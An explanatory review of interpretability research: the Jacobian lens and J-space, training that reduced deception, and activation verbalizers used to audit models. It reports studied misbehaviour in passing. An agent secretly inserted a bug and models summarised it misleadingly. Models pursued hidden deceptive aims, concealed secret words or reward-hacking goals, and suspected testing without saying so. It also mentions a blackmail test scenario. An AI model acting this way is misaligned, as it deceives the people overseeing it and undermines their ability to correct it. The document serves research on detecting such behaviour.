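Gurnee and colleagues use the term "directed modulation" for changing the contents of the J-space by instruction. They told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the top word in several layers was "orange", and other layers contained words for the activity itself, such as "thinking" and "imagery". When told to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, the model copied it correctly, and the readout showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven".

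Such instructions seem to affect the J-space much more than the rest of the activations. When the researchers told the model to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was written in Python, "python" rose sharply in the readout. They also used a probe for Python code with the J-space part removed. This probe barely responded to the instruction but responded strongly to real Python code. The instruction changed what the model could say about the code without making it process the code as Python.

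Control was much weaker when the team wanted to keep a concept out. If they never mentioned the concept, it almost never appeared. Calling it irrelevant made it appear less often than telling the model to focus on it, but it still appeared on some trials. Telling the model not to think about it worked hardly better than mentioning it with no instruction, much as people told not to think about a white bear tend to think about one.

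Naming a category or a sum was also enough to bring its content into the J-space on most trials, and an instruction to concentrate added only a little. Much of the apparent deliberate control in the citrus example may therefore come from the model having read the words "citrus fruits". The difference in results between the "focus on this" and "this is irrelevant" prompts is better evidence of control, because both prompts mention the concept.

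When the model failed to suppress a thought, the readout often contained "damn" or words beginning with "fail". Failure words appeared in 93 per cent of trials, compared with 17 per cent in the version of the model without post-training, and "damn" appeared in 82 per cent, compared with 30 per cent. Neither appeared when the model was told to think about the concept. These words could reflect a state about another state, the second-order representation that stricter definitions of introspection require. But Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that the failure causes these words. The instruction not to think of something may be enough to produce them.

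### Training what a model would say

If a model reasons with representations of things it could say, changing what it would say about a situation might change what it does in that situation. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with a method they call counterfactual reflection training. The training is "counterfactual" because the model learns to answer a question that nobody asks it during its later work.

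Researchers took tasks that Claude Haiku 4.5 had been working on, such as fixing software, stopped each one at a random point, and added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" To produce the answers, they showed the model 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave, and asked for a short reflection on the task. They then removed the principles from the finished examples and trained the model only to produce the reflections. None of the training rewarded or demonstrated honest behaviour in the tasks themselves.

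In the first evaluation, the model had to summarise the progress of an agent that had failed to find a software bug and had secretly inserted one. Another model scored each summary from 0 (openly admitting the fabrication) to 1 (presenting the bug as real). Training lowered the average score from 0.25 to 0.07. In the second evaluation, the model played a professional whose instructions contained a hidden deceptive aim, such as exaggerating legal risks to earn higher fees. Training lowered the average deception score from 0.38 to 0.05. The model wrote no reflections in either evaluation.

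After training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" appeared more often in the readouts before the model replied. Removing the vectors for 176 such words raised the trained model's score on the bug summaries from 0.07 back to 0.22, while the untrained model's stayed at 0.25. This is good evidence that the new contents caused most of the improvement. The evidence is weaker for the role-playing test, where removing 63 vectors raised the trained model's score by 0.18 but also raised the untrained model's by 0.10.

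Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, doubts that the result gives much support to the wider theory. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of reviews Anthropic invited, he argues that several theories of how language models work could have suggested the same training method. This objection is fair for the change in behaviour, but the removal experiment is more specific because it links that change to the vectors the lens picked out.

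### The global workspace comparison

Gurnee and colleagues named their paper after global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness. According to this theory, many specialised processes run in the brain in parallel, without awareness. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace, which has limited room and broadcasts it to the other processes. People can then talk about it, reason with it and hold it in mind.

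The J-space resembles such a workspace in several ways. The MLP in the next layer amplifies J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions, as expected of a format that many parts of the network read. The J-space also has limited capacity. As the model read a list of unrelated words, the readouts contained only about six of the words read so far at any point. When the model read a list of animals, the readouts filled with animals, including some it hadn't read yet, and most of them disappeared once the list switched to colours.

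The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped to develop the theory, call the finding a landmark. They noted that an early draft of the paper lacked evidence of "ignition", the sudden, all-or-nothing entry of information into the human workspace. Gurnee and colleagues then gave the model a blend of two country names in place of one word. In early layers, the activation reflected the proportions of the blend. From about the layer where the J-space begins to carry meaning, the activation was close to that for one country or the other.

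Dehaene and Naccache also stress the differences between brains and language models. Signals in the brain circulate and can sustain a thought, whereas a language model computes each token in a single pass from the first layer to the last. The model has no body, and a conversation doesn't change its connections. Dehaene and Naccache distinguish making information widely available from monitoring oneself, and consider the evidence for self-monitoring preliminary.

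Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who research AI consciousness, accept that some representations in these models are available for both report and reasoning. They are less sure that these representations form a single workspace. Contents useful for arithmetic and contents useful for fiction might become available through separate mechanisms and be largely unrelated. The lens could still find both, because it picks out anything that affects later words. This would also tend to make its vectors unusually influential. Evidence about what controls entry to the J-space would help settle whether there is a single workspace, but Gurnee and colleagues haven't identified that mechanism, and they take no position on whether the model has experiences.

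### A replication and the limits of the lens

Nanda and two junior researchers repeated some of the paper's experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from another company, working from an advance draft. He concludes that the core claims hold, but the individual results were mixed. Swaps changed the model's reports only weakly, and directed modulation had moderate success. The lens worked well for translation between languages and for misspelled words. The tests of rhyme planning and arithmetic failed, perhaps because of mistakes in the set-up or because Qwen is a weaker model.

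On questions with an unstated step, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. The vector for "France" could therefore still work because it resembles the one for "Paris", an explanation that the timing test seemed to rule out in Claude. Nanda suspects that his questions were too easy. He thinks the evidence that models have a kind of working memory is overwhelming, but expresses no strong opinion on the comparison with consciousness.

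Gurnee and colleagues describe the lens as approximate and incomplete. It has one vector per token, so it can name only concepts that the vocabulary expresses in a single token. "Blackmail" appears as "black", and some abstract ideas may not appear at all. The team built an extension that averages the activations just before a given word. It handled longer words much better, but sometimes skipped the intermediate steps and showed the answer too early.

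A readout is also only a list, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to a question, a belief or a guess. Chalmers's proposed log of beliefs and goals would have to tell these apart. The researchers cannot make sense of some readouts.

Anthropic says in its summary that it is now possible to distinguish Claude's deliberate decisions from automatic ones. This claim goes further than the paper, which acknowledges that nobody can yet predict whether a given task will use the J-space.

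### Implications for self-explanation

Gurnee and colleagues tested reports of single concepts, not explanations of decisions. A plausible inference from their results is that a model can report the intermediate results of a process more easily than the process itself. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the readouts contained 21 and 42, and a model that reported those numbers would correctly outline its steps. The readouts need not contain anything about how the model added 4 and 17. If such additions are automatic, a model that has to explain one may fall back on what it has read about addition, as Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to do when it reported carrying the one.

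Asking for an explanation may also change what the model can report. The character count entered the J-space only when a question required it. If a lender asks a model why it refused a loan, the concept "missed payment" may become active because of the question, even if it played no part in the refusal. A readout from the run that made the decision would be better evidence than one taken during the explanation. However, the Spanish passages show that a concept might be present in that earlier readout without having any effect.

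Swaps could provide a more direct test. Researchers could replace "missed payment" with "clean record" in the J-space, then have the model decide the case and explain its decision. If both the decision and the stated reason changed, they would probably have a common source. If the reason changed but the refusal stayed, the explanation would not match the decision, as when the model wrote Spanish and called it French.

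A model may also leave out something it could report. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues first asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between options with no agreed right answer, such as improving animal welfare or keeping food cheap. They then began its reply with the option it had rejected. The word "BUT" was far more prominent in the readout than when they began the reply with its preferred option, yet in 88 per cent of cases the model then argued for the rejected option. The model was able to object. When the team began its reply with a factual error, or with a choice that plainly didn't suit the person described, it argued for the mistake only 3 per cent of the time.

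## Training models to put activations into words

The Jacobian lens gives researchers a ranked list of words for an activation, which they then have to interpret. Another approach is to have a language model describe the activation in sentences. An early version, Patchscopes (2024), needed no training. As Barez and colleagues explain, the researcher gives a model a prompt such as "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?" and replaces its activation at the question mark with one from another run. The model tends to continue the pattern by repeating whatever is in the last position, so its next word is a clue to what the activation contains. But the model was not trained to read activations supplied this way, and it can lose or distort much of what they contain.

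Researchers have since trained models to put activations into words. Training makes the descriptions much better, but it is often hard to tell whether a description comes from the activation, from the text that produced the activation, or from what the describing model had already learned.

### Three designs

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer three kinds of question about a target model: what kind of text activates a given feature, how the output would change if researchers patched in an activation from another run, and how it would change if they removed part of the input, such as a hint. The team used existing interpretability methods to get the correct answers. For example, they ran the target on "Paris is the capital of", replaced one activation with its counterpart from "Rome is the capital of", and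 recorded whether the answer changed from France to Italy. For the first two kinds of question, the trained model, or explainer, receives the feature or activation as though it were a word in the prompt.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to answer any question about an activation. The prompt contains a layer number, one or more placeholder tokens and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" At each placeholder, the researchers add the target's activation v, rescaled to the length of the activation h that is already there:

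h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.

If h has length 50 and v has length 200, the oracle receives v at a quarter of its original length. This scaling lets one oracle read activations from different layers and sources. Its training set had about a million examples of three kinds: questions about instructions the target had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and predictions of the words just before or after the passage the activations came from.

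Both designs learn largely from questions whose answers researchers can already check. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) removed most of this dependence in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. In their system, a verbalizer turns an activation into a few short paragraphs, and a reconstructor predicts the activation from those paragraphs alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for text that leads to an accurate reconstruction.

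| Work | Input | Training signal | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belinda Li and colleagues | A feature, an activation to patch in, or a text with a part to remove | Results of interpretability experiments | A description or a prediction |
| Karvonen and colleagues | One or more activations and any question | Known answers and neighbouring text | A free answer |
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | One activation | Accuracy of the reconstruction | A few paragraphs |

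The reader in these designs usually starts as a copy of the target, and the target itself stays fixed during training.

### Whether a model is its own best explainer

Belinda Li and colleagues tested the hypothesis that models trained to explain their own computations do so more accurately than other models trained to explain them. They call this the privileged access hypothesis. They trained several models, including a copy of Llama-3.1-8B, to describe features of Llama-3.1-8B. A judge model scored each description from 0 to 100 for its similarity to a reference description. The copy scored 76.2, the much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 74.1, and Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. Llama-3.1-8B without this training scored 40.1.

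The gap was wider for whole activations, which the explainers had not seen in training. The team measured how well another model, reading only the description of an activation, could predict where in a text the model's activations would point in the same direction as the one described. The correlation was 0.50 for descriptions from the model's own copy, 0.34 for those from the 70B model and 0.21 for those from Qwen.

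The copy also needed less data. With 0.8 per cent of the training features, it reached 71 to 89 per cent of its final performance on the four measures, compared with 24 to 66 per cent for Qwen.

In the other two tasks, the target was Qwen3-8B and the outsider was Llama-3.1-8B. The figures are the share of predictions that were exactly right.

| Explainer | Effect of patching | Effect of removing a hint |
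|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

A model can therefore learn to describe itself better than the outsiders learned to describe it. But this advantage could come from a shared representational space, without any introspection. A copy receives the target's activations in the format it uses itself, while an outsider first has to learn to translate them.

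The results on features support this explanation. Llama-3-8B, an earlier model in the same family, described Llama-3.1-8B's features as well as Llama-3.1-8B did (77.0), and its whole activations almost as well. The 70B model's correlation on whole activations was only 0.13 until the team first trained a translation between the two models' activations. Belinda Li and colleagues report that explainers did better the more their activations resembled the target's. The access seems to be shared across a family of similar models rather than unique to one model.

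A shared format can't explain the hint task as directly, because the explainer in that task receives only text. A copy may instead be simulating its own answers with and without the hint, which a different model can't do. Binder and colleagues suggested a similar explanation for their models.

Training a model to explain itself also changes its behaviour, so its explanations may describe how it behaved before training or how it behaves now. The correct answers it learns from describe the old behaviour. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained Qwen3-8B to say how its answers would change if part of the prompt were removed, and added a penalty to keep its ordinary behaviour close to the original. The behaviour still drifted a little. Where the old and new behaviour differed, the explanations matched the new behaviour in 79 per cent of cases for hints, 82 per cent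 for verdicts on personal quarrels and 63 per cent for refusals of requests, although the model had seen only labels based on the old behaviour. Without the penalty, the behaviour drifted much further and the explanations matched the old behaviour better.

Guo and colleagues also patched activations at many places in the hint task. Patches that moved the answer tended to move the explanation in the same direction. The correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.53 for the model trained without the penalty. This is good evidence that the trained descriptions depend on the model that gives them. But one would expect the same result if the model predicts its answer by working it out again. Guo and colleagues don't claim the model is aware of its own processing.

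### Asking an oracle about hidden knowledge

The best test of an Activation Oracle is whether it can find information that a model's text doesn't reveal. Karvonen and colleagues used 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B, each trained to help a user guess a secret word without saying it. The oracle, trained only on the original Gemma, named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier tool that looks inside the model. On a Llama model that secretly followed encoded instructions, the oracle scored 59 per cent and the best earlier tool 52 per cent.

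Another test used models trained on biographies of 100 fictional people. The oracle was given activations from a sentence that contained only a person's name and was asked questions such as what the person's favourite food was. Oracles for the open models answered about 14 per cent of questions correctly, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35 per cent correctly. When asked directly, the open models themselves answered over 80 per cent correctly. Some of this gap may arise because the activations lack the answer, since a model needn't recall someone's favourite food when it processes their name.

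Nobody trained the oracles to express uncertainty, and they often give an answer when they are guessing. Their answers also depend on how the question is worded. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simple rewordings changed scores by up to 10 per cent. One oracle, asked about a reply to a request for help with bypassing electronic locks, gave a made-up explanation about memorable brand names. A direct question can also suggest its own answer. If a researcher asks whether a model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle may answer yes because that seems plausible.

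Oracles may be less useful where there is no planted secret. Barez and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which AI agents predicted how edits to a conversation would change a model's behaviour. Agents given tools for reading activations, including oracles, did no better than agents that read only the transcript.

### Descriptions that can be turned back

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues score their autoencoders by the fraction of variance explained:

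FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h is the real activation, ĥ the reconstruction and h̄ the average activation. A reconstructor that always guesses the average gets 0, and a perfect one gets 1. If the average squared error is 0.06 for the reconstructions and 0.20 for the average guess, the score is 0.7. The trained autoencoders reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

The two parts could score well by developing a private code, in which the text doesn't mean what it appears to mean. To check for this, the team paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the text's ordinary meaning.

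Training was unstable unless the verbalizer had a starting point, so the team prompted Claude Opus 4.5 to read passages of text and describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. They then trained the verbalizer to imitate these descriptions, which alone gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. The verbalizer therefore started from another model's guesses about what the activations contain, and the team acknowledges that this introduces unknown biases.

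Descriptions of this kind have helped to explain odd behaviour. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The verbalizer's descriptions mentioned Russian before the reply began, and even before any plausible cue in the user's message. The researchers therefore suspected a fault in the training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language.

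In another case, Opus had to use a tool to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had already worked out 491 before using the tool, and a graph of its features, like the one for 36 + 59, supported this.

Because the reconstructor turns text into activations, researchers can also steer the model by editing a description. They convert the original and edited versions into activations, then add the difference to the model's own activations. In one experiment, they took a description from the end of a couplet's first line, changed "rabbit" to "mouse", and altered related words to match. The model changed its rhyme about half the time. In a second, more convincing experiment, a user asked Opus for an odd number, but the system's instructions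 rewarded even ones, and Opus nearly always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common, although the edit didn't tell the model which kind of number to give.

### Invented details

Verbalizers' descriptions also contain false claims. One description of a passage about Korean historical records included a source, *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. False claims stayed about as common throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved. On average, deleting a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this test can't reliably show whether a particular claim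 is true.

These checks cover only claims about the text, which anyone can compare with the original. Claims about what the model believes or intends are more interesting and much harder to check. The researchers tried an indirect check of one such claim, that Opus suspected it was being tested. They counted a conversation if at least one of 50 sampled descriptions mentioned this suspicion. In 10 of 16 sets of tests, they counted more than 5 per cent of conversations, and in seven of those ten sets Opus never wrote that it suspected a test. They counted 4 per cent of ordinary coding sessions. The share counted also rose and fell as expected when they steered Opus towards or away from the idea of being tested.

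This makes the descriptions useful for comparing sets of tests, but they don't give the true rate of suspicion. In a test that gave Opus a chance to blackmail an engineer, the descriptions revealed suspicion less often than Opus's own writing did, apparently because 50 tokens from a very long response could easily miss the relevant part.

### Benchmarks that don't need the activations

A correct answer about an activation may not come from the activation. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2025) examined Patchscopes and LatentQA, the method that Activation Oracles extend. Earlier studies had tested methods like these on factual questions, such as the currency of a country that the target model had read about. The researchers gave the same questions to a model that saw the target model's text but none of its activations.

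| Average accuracy on six sets of questions | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LatentQA | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |
| Text alone | 64% | 68% |

A reader that can identify the country from the activations can supply the currency from its own knowledge. To test whether activations preserve enough of the text for this, Millicent Li and colleagues trained one model to reconstruct the text from the activations and had another answer questions using the reconstruction. This method was as accurate as LatentQA on questions about currencies but less accurate on questions about which sport an athlete played, scoring at most 76 per cent against LatentQA's 84. When the team used readers with knowledge the target lacked, the readers often answered from that knowledge.

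The secret-word test is less open to this objection, because the word was not in the text and the oracle could not have learned it in training. But *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists reconstruction of the text as one reason oracles are hard to evaluate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a model given the full text would probably do well on their accuracy tests too, and use those tests only to compare autoencoders.

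Their most impressive audit raises a similar difficulty. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden aim of exploiting flaws in the models that score answers during training. It had learned about these flaws from documents describing a fictional Oxford study. AI agents with an autoencoder could discover this aim without access to the training data, and the verbalizer sometimes named the Oxford study. But the verbalizer had started as a copy of the target, so it had the same knowledge in its own weights and could have drawn on that rather than on the activation. This may not matter to an auditor who wants to know what the target has learned, but it should matter a great deal to a researcher who wants to know what one activation contained.

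### Reports that follow the wrong signal

A model that reports on itself while reading a text can also go wrong through the causal bypass described earlier. If a neuron is usually active at words about money, a model could learn to report high activity at the word "loan" just by reading the word. If researchers set the neuron to zero and the model still reports high activity, the report is not based on the neuron.

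*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* describes this test for single neurons, attention weights and sparse autoencoder features in small models. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models' reports usually correlated well with the natural values, but when the researchers replaced those values, the reports often didn't match the new ones. Some reports on early layers did, with correlations as high as 0.86 for neurons, but reports on late layers were no better than chance except near the end of the text.

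The proposed remedy is to replace values during training as well. The model then learns from a combined loss,

L = w·L_natural + (1 − w)·L_replaced + β·L_drift,

where the first two terms measure its errors on natural and replaced values, w sets the balance between them, and the third term penalises changes to its ordinary behaviour. This made the reports follow the replaced values much better, and it helped with natural values too, especially in unfamiliar text such as Bengali. But a model trained on some neurons or layers couldn't report on others. When the researchers identified features by a description in words, the models could predict the natural values of new features but not the altered ones, which is the bypass again. A developer would therefore have to train and test a model on each signal that mattered.

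A separate verbalizer avoids this problem because it receives the activation and not the surrounding text, but it can still infer more than the activation contains.

### Who gains the knowledge

Even an accurate verbalizer informs the people who read its output but not the model it describes. If a lender used one on a mortgage model and learned that a missed payment had decided an application, the model would still make its next decision exactly as before. Barez and colleagues say that researchers generally don't count separate explainers as models interpreting themselves, but that the distinction is less clear when the explainer began as a copy of the model it explains.

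Keeping the verbalizer separate from its target model may help with oversight. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a verbalizer might report honestly even if its target would lie, because its training rewards a complete description of the activation. Self-understanding, however, requires that the model making the decision can itself use the information.

Training the deciding model to explain itself brings the explanation closer to the computation behind the decision, but doesn't guarantee that the explanation draws on it. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that a model explains itself in a further computation, which may never use the representation that drove the decision. If the explanation leaves out a factor, readers can't tell from the transcript whether this further computation ignored the factor or used it without naming it.

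The work on causal bypass proposes making the knowledge useful to the model itself. A model making an important decision, such as whether to approve a loan, would have to report the features that influenced it and could then use the report to correct itself. So far the method has produced models that can read out one internal value at a time. Critics could fairly call this a probe built into the model. Training a model to compare two such values, or to change its behaviour because of one, remains future work.
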